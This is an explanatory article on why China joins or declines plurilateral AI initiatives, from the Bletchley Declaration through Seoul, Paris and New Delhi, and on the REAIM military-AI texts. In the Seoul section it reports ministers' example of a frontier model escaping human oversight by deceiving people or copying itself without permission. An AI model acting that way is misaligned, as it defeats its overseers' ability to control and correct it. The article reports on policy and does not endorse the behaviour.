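# China's participation in plurilateral AI initiatives, from the Bletchley Declaration to the Paris AI Action Summit, and why Beijing joins them

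## What are plurilateral AI initiatives, and what did China want before it joined one?

Since November 2023, governments have held four summits on artificial intelligence, first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Chinese officials attended all four. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul in 2024, signed the Paris statement in 2025 and endorsed the New Delhi declaration in 2026. None of these texts is legally binding, and none came from the United Nations, where China says it wants the world to decide how to govern AI.

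The summits are plurilateral initiatives, meaning that some states take part, by invitation or by choice, and others do not. A common explanation for why Beijing joins them, the exclusion argument, is that it fears being left out of the main conversations on AI governance and wants to keep some influence over them. China's attendance, signatures and speeches are on the public record, but anyone who explains its conduct has to infer its motives.

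### Bilateral, plurilateral, multilateral

The term "plurilateral" comes from trade. The UK government's *Delivering Plurilateral Trade Agreements within the World Trade Organization* sets out its strict sense, in which an agreement between two WTO members is bilateral, an agreement among all of them is multilateral, and anything in between is plurilateral. Under Article II of the agreement that established the WTO, multilateral trade agreements bind every member, while plurilateral ones bind only the members that have accepted them.

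AI diplomacy has taken bilateral, plurilateral and multilateral forms. The political scientist Naoko Eto notes in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives* that the United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. That arrangement was bilateral. The Bletchley summit, for which Britain chose the guests, was plurilateral. The Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024, is multilateral because every UN member has a seat in the Assembly. It provides for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

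Definitions of "multilateral" vary. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) starts from a classic definition of multilateralism as any coordination among three or more states according to general principles. The summits meet that definition. The narrower sense, in which multilateral means open to all states, suits the Chinese case better, because Chinese officials object to forums that, unlike the UN, are limited to invited states. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also distinguishes the terms in its pledge to support research alongside "multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral collaboration".

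Unlike plurilateral trade agreements, which bind the states that join them, the AI summit declarations are not binding. A plurilateral AI initiative also need not be small or include China. The New Delhi declaration has the support of 90 countries, nearly half the UN's membership. In November 2026, ten countries including India and the United States signed a declaration on AI supply chains as part of Pax Silica, a partnership that Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes in the context of competition with China.

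### How a summit text comes about, and what a signature means

The host of an AI summit decides whom to invite, and the summit series has no charter that entitles a state to attend. Singapore's prime minister joined the leaders' session in Seoul "at the invitation of" the South Korean president and the British prime minister, according to *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

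Officials negotiate most of the text before the leaders arrive. EU governments received the Paris text, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. It was complete except for the number of countries in its opening words, "Participants from XX countries", though negotiators changed a sentence on governance after that date. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) went to EU delegations on 10 February 2026, nine days before the New Delhi gathering. It is labelled "revised" and lists the endorsing countries as A, B, C. The declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published afterwards differs from it only in small corrections of language.

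By the time ministers speak at a summit, most governments mainly have to decide whether to sign, so a state that wants different wording has to ask for it earlier. At least one Chinese expert had the chance to do so before the New Delhi summit. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing (I-AIIG, 2026) reports that its vice dean, Liang Zheng, took part in several rounds of preparatory consultations and made detailed recommendations on the final documents. The institute gives no example of a recommendation that the drafters adopted.

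A government "signs" one of these texts, loosely speaking, by agreeing that the host may list it as a supporter. No parliament ratifies the text and no body checks compliance. Table.Media's *AI summit in Paris* (2025) described the Paris statement as non-binding, and Fortune (2026) used the same term for the New Delhi declaration. The wording also leaves little to enforce. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "resolve" to cooperate but recognise that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws. In the New Delhi declaration, they mostly "take note of" frameworks that are themselves voluntary.

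The lists of supporters can also grow after a summit ends. New Zealand was not on Britain's list of countries represented at Bletchley, but it joined the declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit. When the New Delhi summit closed, India's IT minister counted 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The official list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Supporters take on no legal obligation, but they can face political pressure because other governments can quote their public position back to them.

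An invitation, attendance and a signature are therefore separate facts, and different people decide them. The three are easy to confuse because they coincided at Bletchley, where the countries that attended were the same ones that agreed to the declaration, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

The hosts of the AI Seoul Summit invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. The leaders had met the day before, when ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, according to Australia's Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China's absence from that declaration therefore reflects the hosts' choice and is no evidence of what Beijing thought of it. China did attend the ministers'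 session, according to a list of participating governments from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024), but it is not among the 27 countries named in the resulting *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024).

The United States and Britain both attended the Paris summit but declined to sign its declaration, DW (2025) reported. Attendance can also be disputed. China said its delegate had joined the senior meeting on the second day at Bletchley, but Britain had left China off its list of participants, The Japan Times (2023) reported.

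China and the United States have both signed at two of the four summits. In Seoul only Washington signed, and in Paris only Beijing.

| Summit | Date | Host | Leading Chinese official | China signed? | United States signed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | No name in the UK government's account | No | Yes (ministers' statement) |
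| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Yes | No |
| New Delhi | 19 February 2026 | India | Chen Jiachang, vice minister of science and technology | Yes | Yes |

### China's position in October 2023

On 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering built around China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five days later, China's ambassador to the United Nations forwarded the document to the Secretary-General (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). Eto judged it short and lacking in depth. That is fair with regard to implementation, since it contains no timetable, budget or design for an institution. It is much more specific about what China wants other governments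 to do and stop doing.

The first of those demands is equality. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The mention of "social system" matters to a one-party state because it means that a country's political system is no reason to deny it the technology. The document also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' development of AI, as well as barriers and supply-chain disruption caused by "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". This passage doesn't name a country, but it seems aimed at the United States, which had been restricting China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022.

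On sovereignty, China asks suppliers of AI products and services to obey the laws of the countries they sell to. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in another state's internal affairs and "social systems". Eto sees these positions partly as a defence of China's domestic rules, and expects Beijing to justify its AI regulation as protection against outside interference. Those rules already included a 2023 requirement that generative AI services uphold "core socialist values".

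The remaining demands concerned who makes the rules. China wanted developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice in AI governance, and to receive help catching up. It also supported "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". This position was cautious, because China did not propose a particular body, offer to accept its authority, or claim that the UN should be the only place where governments discuss AI.

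China's preference for the UN has lasted. Kong (2025), in *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance*, a brief from the National University of Singapore, found that China still stressed the UN's role while attending the summits and using its own platforms, including the Belt and Road. In February 2026 the state-owned *China Daily* published *Conflicting views*, an essay by Khodachek and Leksyutina (2026) that places the UN at the centre of China's approach and regional organisations in a complementary role. The two scholars are based in Russia and do not speak for Beijing, but a state newspaper is unlikely to print an account of Chinese policy that officials would disown.

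Alongside the complaints, the Initiative contains a fair amount of safety policy. China calls for testing and assessing AI systems according to their level of risk, for research to make them easier to explain and predict, and for AI that "always remains under human control". Much of this would not have stood out in a British or American paper of the same month, and China was therefore already familiar with the subject of a summit on the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

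Two ministries represent this policy at the summits. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs handles the diplomacy. It published the Initiative and explained it to the press, and one of its ambassadors took it to the UN. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued the day the Initiative was released, lists the objection to exclusive groups, the UN institution and help for developing countries among the core components. It omits the clauses on sovereignty and supply-chain barriers.

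Most of the people who speak for China come from the Ministry of Science and Technology. Its vice ministers represented China at Bletchley and in New Delhi, and the ministry told reporters that Wu had attended the second day at Bletchley. The division of labour with the Foreign Ministry is not strict. Foreign Ministry officials also went to New Delhi, and Chen Jiachang, the science vice minister, delivered a diplomatic message at the plenary there by presenting Xi's Initiative. In Paris, a vice premier, who outranks both ministries, represented China instead. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also promotes the Initiative, mainly in its work on technical standards.

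### Why attend a meeting of invited states?

Although China wants the UN in charge of governing AI, the Initiative does not commit it to staying away from a summit where Britain picks the guests. The Initiative objects to groups formed to obstruct other countries, and a meeting that includes Brazil, India, Kenya and China itself is hard to describe that way. There was also no UN institution for governing AI that China could have gone to instead, and the Initiative called for talks about creating one.

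Staying away could also have put China at a disadvantage. Eto argues that the Xi administration "probably thinks" of AI rule-making as a competition in its own right, though this is an outside reading of Chinese thinking. If it is right, principles that a smaller group agrees first can shape what the UN discusses later, and the Bletchley signatories did undertake to contribute "to broader international discussions". A state with hopes for the UN would then have reason to care about texts drafted elsewhere. But the texts are not binding, which limits what China would lose by not signing one, as well as what it commits to by signing.

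A summit also gave China an audience for the Initiative, and the evidence for this motive is firmer because Chinese officials described the plan themselves. In the week of the Bletchley meeting, Gao Lin, a bureau director at the Cyberspace Administration, proposed promoting the Initiative "across various platforms and occasions", according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* that the delegates in England promoted the Initiative, planned bilateral talks on the side and called the summit an important platform for dialogue. They also offered to help build "an international mechanism with universal participation", whereas Bletchley included only 28 countries and the EU.

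## How did China come to sign the Bletchley Declaration?

Britain invited China to Bletchley against the wishes of at least one close ally and of critics inside the governing Conservative Party. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced the AI Safety Summit in June 2023 during a visit to the United States. According to Asian Lite's *AI a danger for multilateralism, says Dowden* (2023), it was at first to be a meeting of "like-minded countries". That phrase normally excludes China, but by August British officials were keen for China to attend.

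### The dispute over the invitation

Japan, which chaired the G7 in 2023, told Britain that it would not support inviting China to the summit. The Japanese business daily Nikkei broke the story, and the Chinese Communist Party newspaper Global Times relayed it in *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023). Japan thought it was too early to bring China into top-level talks because the G7 had not yet reached a consensus on AI. Nikkei reported that one alternative was a separate summit for G7 leaders only. Global Times has an interest in stories about Western disunity, but Nikkei's account came from Japanese and British government sources.

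Japan was not alone. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy at CSIS, wrote in The Wire China that many "like-minded" countries wanted to settle their own approach to frontier AI before working out how to include an authoritarian state. Others argued that any attempt at a global agreement would fail without China, and they prevailed.

James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation on 19 September. VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* quotes his statement that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology. A member of Parliament then asked what the invitation would mean for national security. The science department repeated Cleverly's sentence in its written answer, which the UK Parliament published as *China* (2023), and added that misuse of frontier AI could lead to biological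 or cyber attacks. Because such risks cross borders, the department judged it to be in Britain's own interest for China to attend.

The British government may not have intended to admit China to every session. In September The Guardian reported that Sunak was considering excluding Chinese officials from half the summit for fear of spying, according to Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023). The state-run China Daily objected to partial admission in an 18 September editorial, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), a day before Cleverly confirmed that China would be invited.

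The loudest protest in Britain came on 26 October, six days before the summit opened, when Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote that the invitation had left her "deeply disturbed" and asked him to withdraw it. She argued that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything agreed there, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023). *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports that some critics likened the policy to "appeasement". Truss's point about broken promises mattered less than it seemed, since the declaration contained very little that a government could be caught breaking. Other lawmakers raised a harder objection, asking whether a military rival belonged in meetings about sensitive technology at all. The idea of keeping Chinese officials out of some sessions partly addressed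 this concern.

Sunak defended the decision the same day. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (UK government, 2023), he conceded that some people wanted China excluded but said that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. His minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, said in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that a world in which China had one method of making AI safe and everybody else had another "would not be safe".

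Britain also invited China for reasons of prestige. The invitation looked inconsistent, because the government's foreign policy review had called China an "epoch-defining" challenge and Britain had barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) partly attributed the invitation to Sunak's ambition to make Britain a leader in AI regulation. Several G7 leaders were staying away, and Chinese attendance would give the meeting weight it otherwise lacked. Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that without China the summit might lose all its significance.

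### Beijing accepts, and keeps its hosts waiting

Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, announced on 26 October that China had accepted the invitation. According to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023), he expected Chinese officials to come but would wait to see who turned up. Sunak also told reporters that he could not be 100% certain they would attend. On 31 October, the eve of the summit, Beijing still had not said whom it would send.

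Chatham House thought China was leaving room for a last-minute withdrawal, and linked this to Washington's decision to tighten its controls on AI chips on 17 October. The timing is consistent with that reading. China's foreign ministry angrily accused the United States of violating the principles of competition and of a market economy, and the day after the new controls, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which includes a clause against technological barriers. Still, governments often confirm delegations late, and Beijing does not appear to have set conditions publicly.

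China also had some warning of what it would be signing. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported on 19 October that Sunak wanted the participating countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". Global Times mentioned the draft wording in its coverage before the summit. *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023), a China Daily report, said that governments agreed the declaration before the opening session. China therefore decided to sign before Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology who led its delegation, spoke at the summit. It is not known what, if anything, China changed in the draft.

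### Wu's speech

Wu spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November alongside Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary. In an interview in NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023), Donelan called China's decision to attend "massive" and compared AI to climate change, on which countries achieve little by acting alone.

Much of what Wu said about safety would have suited his hosts. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reported that he wanted a system for testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk, and that he said AI must always remain under human control. He also said China would talk to all sides about regulation and help build a global framework.

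He also made two points that were less comfortable for the American beside him. He said all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size and scale", according to the official translation quoted by Coulter and Sandle for Reuters. He then called for countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology available to the public on open-source terms. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, connected both remarks to the rivalry with the United States. He took the first as an allusion to the chip controls and the second as a defence of releasing models openly. China benefits from open release, but some in the West had begun to doubt it because anyone, including criminals, can use the models.

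The line about equal rights came almost word for word from the Global AI Governance Initiative, though the Initiative's list also includes "social system", which the translated speech left out. Wu presented the Initiative to the plenary. The Wire China reports that his ministry, the science ministry, had drafted it with the Cyberspace Administration. Gale and Xing report that he also asked for the Global South to have more say in governing AI. CGTN (2023), China's international state broadcaster, described China as taking part "as a developing country".

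This promotion had a small effect on the official record. In the chair's summary of the summit, the UK government listed China's Initiative among the efforts that participants had mentioned, alongside a South Korean proposal and the African Union's plans for a continental AI strategy. It also noted that participants had discussed China's domestic rules along with those of the EU and the United States. However, the summary is Britain's own account, and no other government signed it. The Bletchley Declaration itself includes none of the Initiative's distinctive demands.

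### What the declaration contains

The Bletchley Declaration is about two pages of principles and intentions. It covers AI in general, including fairness, privacy and deceptive content, but focuses on "frontier" AI, which it defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition also includes narrower systems with comparably dangerous abilities. Because the standard is the best current model, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 would no longer be there in 2026.

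The signatories warned that people may deliberately misuse such systems, or that developers may fail to make them act as humans intend, which researchers call the problem of alignment. Governments were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The signatories also included a sentence Sunak had been pressing for, which says the most significant capabilities of frontier models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They did not say how likely such harm was or when it might occur, and they did not mention human extinction.

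The Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, sets out a two-part agenda for responding to AI risks. In the first, scientific part, governments will identify risks that concern them all and build a shared, evidence-based understanding of them, which they will update as models improve. The second part covers policy, where the wording changes from "shared" to "respective". Each country builds its own risk-based policies, collaborating "as appropriate" and in line with its own circumstances and laws. Those policies should include more transparency from companies that develop frontier AI, ways of measuring and testing safety, and expertise within government.

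In a separate passage on developing countries, the signatories say international collaboration should involve a broad range of partners. They welcome policies that could help developing countries with AI capacity building, which means acquiring the skills and institutions to use and govern the technology. They promise no money or seats in any body. At the summit, Britain announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa, with partners including Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation, but this was not part of the declaration that China signed.

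| What China had asked for, in the Initiative or in Wu's speech | What the declaration has |
|---|---|
| Testing and assessment of AI by level of risk | Risk-based national policies, with tools for safety testing |
| Help for developing countries | A welcome for policies that could help them |
| A stronger voice for developing countries | "Inclusive" dialogue, with no promise of representation |
| An AI institution within the UN framework | Nothing; the UN appears only in connection with its development goals |
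| Equal rights to develop and use AI | Nothing |
| An end to technological barriers and exclusive groups | Nothing |
| Sharing of AI on open-source terms | Nothing |

China thus signed a text that reflected its position on safety and part of its position on development, but left out its complaints about the United States. The text committed China to little. China endorsed the view that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm and that the companies developing it bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety. It also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet the other signatories again in 2024. It did not have to let foreigners inspect a Chinese model, report large training runs, license developers or change any law. The declaration did not cover chips or military AI.

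China already had a domestic policy of regulating AI by risk. That October, it had issued trial rules requiring institutions doing sensitive AI research to set up ethics review committees. The declaration's references to human rights might have been more awkward for Beijing. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China was using its advanced work on computer vision for surveillance at home, "somewhat counter to the values" in the international agreements it signs.

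One result of the summit went a little further than the declaration. Every country present, including China, welcomed Britain's plan for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, to be led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The report's advisory panel would consist of representatives from the participating countries, so the work was open to China.

### Where was Wu on the second day?

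Wu was not seen in public on 2 November. He was missing from the official handshakes, the group photograph and Britain's list of participants. The day before, Dowden had told Bloomberg TV that some sessions were for like-minded countries and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join". At the closing press conference, a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China from the final day. Sunak did not answer directly, but said he had achieved the outcome he wanted.

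Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that on 3 November China's science ministry said Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the Thursday, contradicting the impression that he had stayed away. When Reuters asked why Wu had not appeared in public, the ministry referred the question to the British. A British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries' attendance.

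The two versions look incompatible mainly because press reports treated the second day as a single meeting. The UK government's programme had two parallel tracks. Sunak would convene a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan would reconvene her international counterparts to agree next steps. The guest list for Sunak's first session in The National (2023) did not include China. It named the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN in person, and Japan, South Korea and Singapore by video.

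Triolo's account in The Wire China fits this arrangement. He describes a "strange compromise" under which Wu joined the ministers' meeting but not the like-minded one, where the photographers were. He places the second meeting later in the day, whereas the programme schedules both tracks at the same time, but this does not affect who attended which meeting. A commentary in the South China Morning Post also reports that Chinese officials attended on both days but were absent from one meeting on safety and security risks.

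So Wu was most likely at Donelan's meeting, unannounced, and shut out of Sunak's. The Chinese ministry had an interest in denying a snub, but Britain could easily have refuted a false claim and chose not to comment. The chair's summary also supports this conclusion. It says that the countries at the summit agreed on 2 November to support Bengio's report and that digital ministers committed to working on it together, which would be odd wording if China had left after the first day.

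Britain's reasons for keeping quiet are less clear. Dowden's remark suggests that it wanted to show its allies and backbenchers a meeting without China. Reuters also mentioned protocol, since Wu was junior to guests such as US Vice President Kamala Harris and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. That might explain why he wasn't in the photograph, but it is unlikely to explain why the list omitted him.

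### The testing agreement

Sunak's group produced the summit's most practical result, an agreement in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) to collaborate on testing the next generation of AI models. The parties were the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, along with AI companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and the French firm Mistral.

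Under the plan, governments would ensure that outside evaluators tested frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release, for dangers to national security, public safety and society. They would share the results, where safe, with other countries where the model would be used. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing and research, as its contribution. "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework," Sunak said of the companies in a UK government release (2023). The agreement was voluntary, like the declaration, and governments said only that they "plan to" do most of these things, but unlike the declaration it dealt with access to actual models.

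Neither China nor any Chinese company was part of it. Alibaba and Tencent sent regional managers to Bletchley, while most of the Western companies sent chief executives or other very senior people. Baidu, which made China's best-known chatbot at the time, was invited but did not come. Triolo thinks this was probably because officials in Beijing had given the company no clear guidance. Huawei and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were almost certainly not invited.

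China was outside the agreement, and its British hosts had arranged the day so that it would be. The agreement came out of a meeting from which Britain had kept China away, and the text refers to cooperation between governments "with aligned interests". Whether China also refused to join is unclear. Reuters reported that the science ministry would not say why China "did not agree to the proposal", which implies that somebody had put it to Beijing, but no published document shows an offer to China.

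Seventeen other signatories of the declaration were also outside the testing plan, among them India, Brazil, Israel and the Netherlands. China's absence mattered more because it had so many developers. Chinese companies had launched at least 130 large language models, 40% of the world's total and second only to the American share, according to a count by the broker CLSA that Reuters reported that week. Wu had called for a testing system the day before, so testing itself was unlikely to be the obstacle. Any disagreement would have been over who did the testing. Triolo doubted that Beijing would let its companies join schemes it was likely to regard as American or "like-minded" projects, especially while Washington was cutting off their supply of chips.

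Britain's later account did not clearly distinguish the group behind the declaration from the group behind the testing agreement. The government's statement to Parliament on 9 November, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), listed both agreements among the achievements of the summit's "unprecedented range of attendees" and did not mention China by name.

### How observers read the signature

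Chinese state media treated the signature as evidence that nobody could govern AI without China. Xinhua's dispatch from the opening day covered China's proposals at length but did not mention the declaration. Global Times covered the declaration but overstated it, reporting that the signatories saw AI as a "catastrophic risk to humanity". In Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), Li Zonghui, a specialist in AI law at a university in Nanjing, predicted that people looking back for the origin of AI governance would think of the declaration first. He said China could speak for the Global South and offer an alternative to Western regulation by allowing commercial use of a technology first and adding rules as needed.

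In the same article, Qin An of the China Society of Police Law complained about the second day. He took Dowden's remark as proof that Western countries were forming a "small circle" against China under American influence. Global Times accused these countries of courting China in some areas while trying to isolate it in others. The praise and the complaint are consistent, because both rest on the claim that China is entitled to participate fully, and Bletchley had let it participate only in part. These were scholars speaking in a party newspaper, though. Officials were more restrained, and the science ministry's reply to Reuters contained no protest.

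After China signed, Sunak reminded reporters that some people had opposed inviting it and others had thought an agreement with it impossible. "Both were wrong," he said, according to Reuters. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Gill thought the prime minister had withstood the controversy, helped by Elon Musk, who called Chinese involvement "essential". A year later, *How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier* (Singer, 2024) called the invitation politically difficult but correct.

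Foreign analysts disagreed about how much the signature meant for relations between Beijing and Washington. Sim's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* quotes Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre, who found it "very significant" that the two had put their differences aside. Drexel thought that anyone who saw the two countries coming together was overlooking the broader relationship, because the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China in AI. He added that American diplomats complained that Beijing habitually subordinated common problems such as climate change to its rivalry with Washington. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, by contrast, cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, on which the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated while remaining enemies. The comparison shows that rivals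 can agree on a narrow danger, but not that China and the United States did so at Bletchley, since the declaration, unlike the treaty, created no binding obligations.

Drexel was also unsure how much worry about the technology had led China to sign. A week before the summit, Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, and other Chinese academics had joined Western colleagues in a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected that the Chinese academics had cleared it with officials first. If so, the government may have shared their concern, or it may have seen other advantages in joining the discussion.

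Triolo wrote that before the next summit, due in South Korea within six months, Beijing would have to decide which of its officials, scientists and companies should take part, and on what terms.

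## Why did China decline to sign in Seoul and on military AI?

Beijing sent a delegation to the next AI summit, in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. In September it declined to endorse a text on military AI at a separate meeting in the same city, and in February 2026 it declined to endorse that text's successor in Spain. If China joins these initiatives for fear of being left out, its decisions not to sign on these three occasions still need explaining.

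### Who signed in Seoul

Leaders met by video on the first day, without China. Ministers met in person on the second, and accounts differ on whether China signed anything there. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, a think tank, wrote that Chinese representatives and companies signed "ministerial and business statements". The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign.

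The Independent was right. China is missing from the list of signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and from the versions that Australia's Department of Industry and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published. The foundation may have confused two documents, since the Chinese company Zhipu AI did sign a pledge for AI developers at the summit.

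The Japanese ministry also named 19 governments as main participants in the ministers' session. All of them except China adopted the statement, as did nine other countries. Brazil, which had signed at Bletchley, is also missing from the statement, but the ministry did not list it as a participant.

Britain, the co-host, did not complain. It noted that Chinese officials, academics and leading companies had attended in person and engaged in the discussions on AI safety, and said it looked forward to "continued engagement". No public record shows whether China asked for changes before it declined to sign.

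### What ministers added to the Bletchley text

At Bletchley, governments agreed that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm and left each country to respond in its own way. In Seoul, ministers planned to identify risk thresholds, the levels at which a model's dangers would be severe unless reduced, and they wanted proposals ready before the Paris summit. They gave two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

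Ministers also recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models built in their countries, where those models could pose severe risks. At Bletchley, external testing had been part of Sunak's separate agreement, which Britain negotiated without China. The Seoul text for ministers, including China's, now contained a softer version. Ministers planned to share evaluation datasets and write safety testing guidelines through AI safety institutes like the one Britain had launched at Bletchley. China had no such institute in May 2024, although the text also allowed for "other relevant institutions".

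The leaders, meeting without China, supported a code of conduct for AI developers that came out of the G7's Hiroshima Process and undertook to promote "democratic values". Some of this wording might have put Beijing off, but none of it is in the ministers' statement. The ministers did, however, describe their own work as implementing priorities "discussed on day 1 of the AI Seoul Summit", so by signing, China would have agreed to carry forward a discussion that its hosts had kept it out of.

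Other passages were close to what China wanted. Ministers stressed the importance of multilateral discussion of AI safety, called for tests that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, and encouraged developing countries to take part. Beijing's demands on equal rights, technological barriers and a UN institution were missing, but China had signed the Bletchley Declaration without them. The commitments were also no firmer than those at Bletchley, since most begin with words such as "plan to" or "aim towards".

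### Explanations for the May refusal

Beijing does not seem to have given a public reason. The closest thing to an account of Chinese thinking is Kong's 2025 brief for the National University of Singapore, which attributes the refusal to a perception that the framework excluded the perspectives of China and of developing countries. This fits the Global AI Governance Initiative, which objects to exclusive groups. However, the brief's summary does not trace the perception to any official or document. It also refers to "the declaration" of the second summit, which might mean the leaders' declaration, which China had no opportunity to sign.

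The claim about developing countries is hard to reconcile with the list of signatories, which includes India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Beijing may still have thought that the text neglected developing countries' interests, but these governments evidently did not find it exclusionary enough to refuse to sign.

The claim about China itself is more plausible, since China was the only country attending that did not sign. But the organisers had used the same invitation list as at Bletchley, as CSIS notes, and China had signed there in 2023 despite being only partially admitted. Resentment at partial admission may have contributed to the refusal, but it does not by itself explain why China signed at Bletchley and declined six months later.

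The text had changed more than the guest list had. By signing, China would have endorsed a plan for governments to decide which models are too dangerous, using tests developed largely by institutes in the United States and allied countries. Triolo had doubted that Beijing would let its companies join a scheme of this kind. It is reasonable to infer from the documents that China declined because of this plan. That explanation is probably better than Kong's, but it is no better documented. There may also have been a more mundane reason, such as a delegation without authority to sign.

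### China's first signature on military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are a second case for comparison. The Netherlands and South Korea began this plurilateral series in The Hague on 15–16 February 2023. The hosts have kept the title and format, but the texts have changed a good deal.

| Meeting | Text | States endorsing | China | United States | Human control of nuclear weapons |
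|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes | No clause |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | No | Yes | Yes, including actions that inform or execute a decision |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No | No clause |

China endorsed the Call to Action nine months before Bletchley, so the Bletchley Declaration was not the first plurilateral AI text it had supported. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), participants agreed that the responsible use of military AI belonged higher on the political agenda. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 states behind it, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. (A later news report, in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration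 on AI use in military*, leaves China out of the endorsements at both The Hague and Seoul. That is wrong about The Hague.)

The text required little. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* called it "modest" and reported that academics and human rights experts complained that it was not binding and did not address AI-guided drones. China used the occasion to recommend working through the UN.

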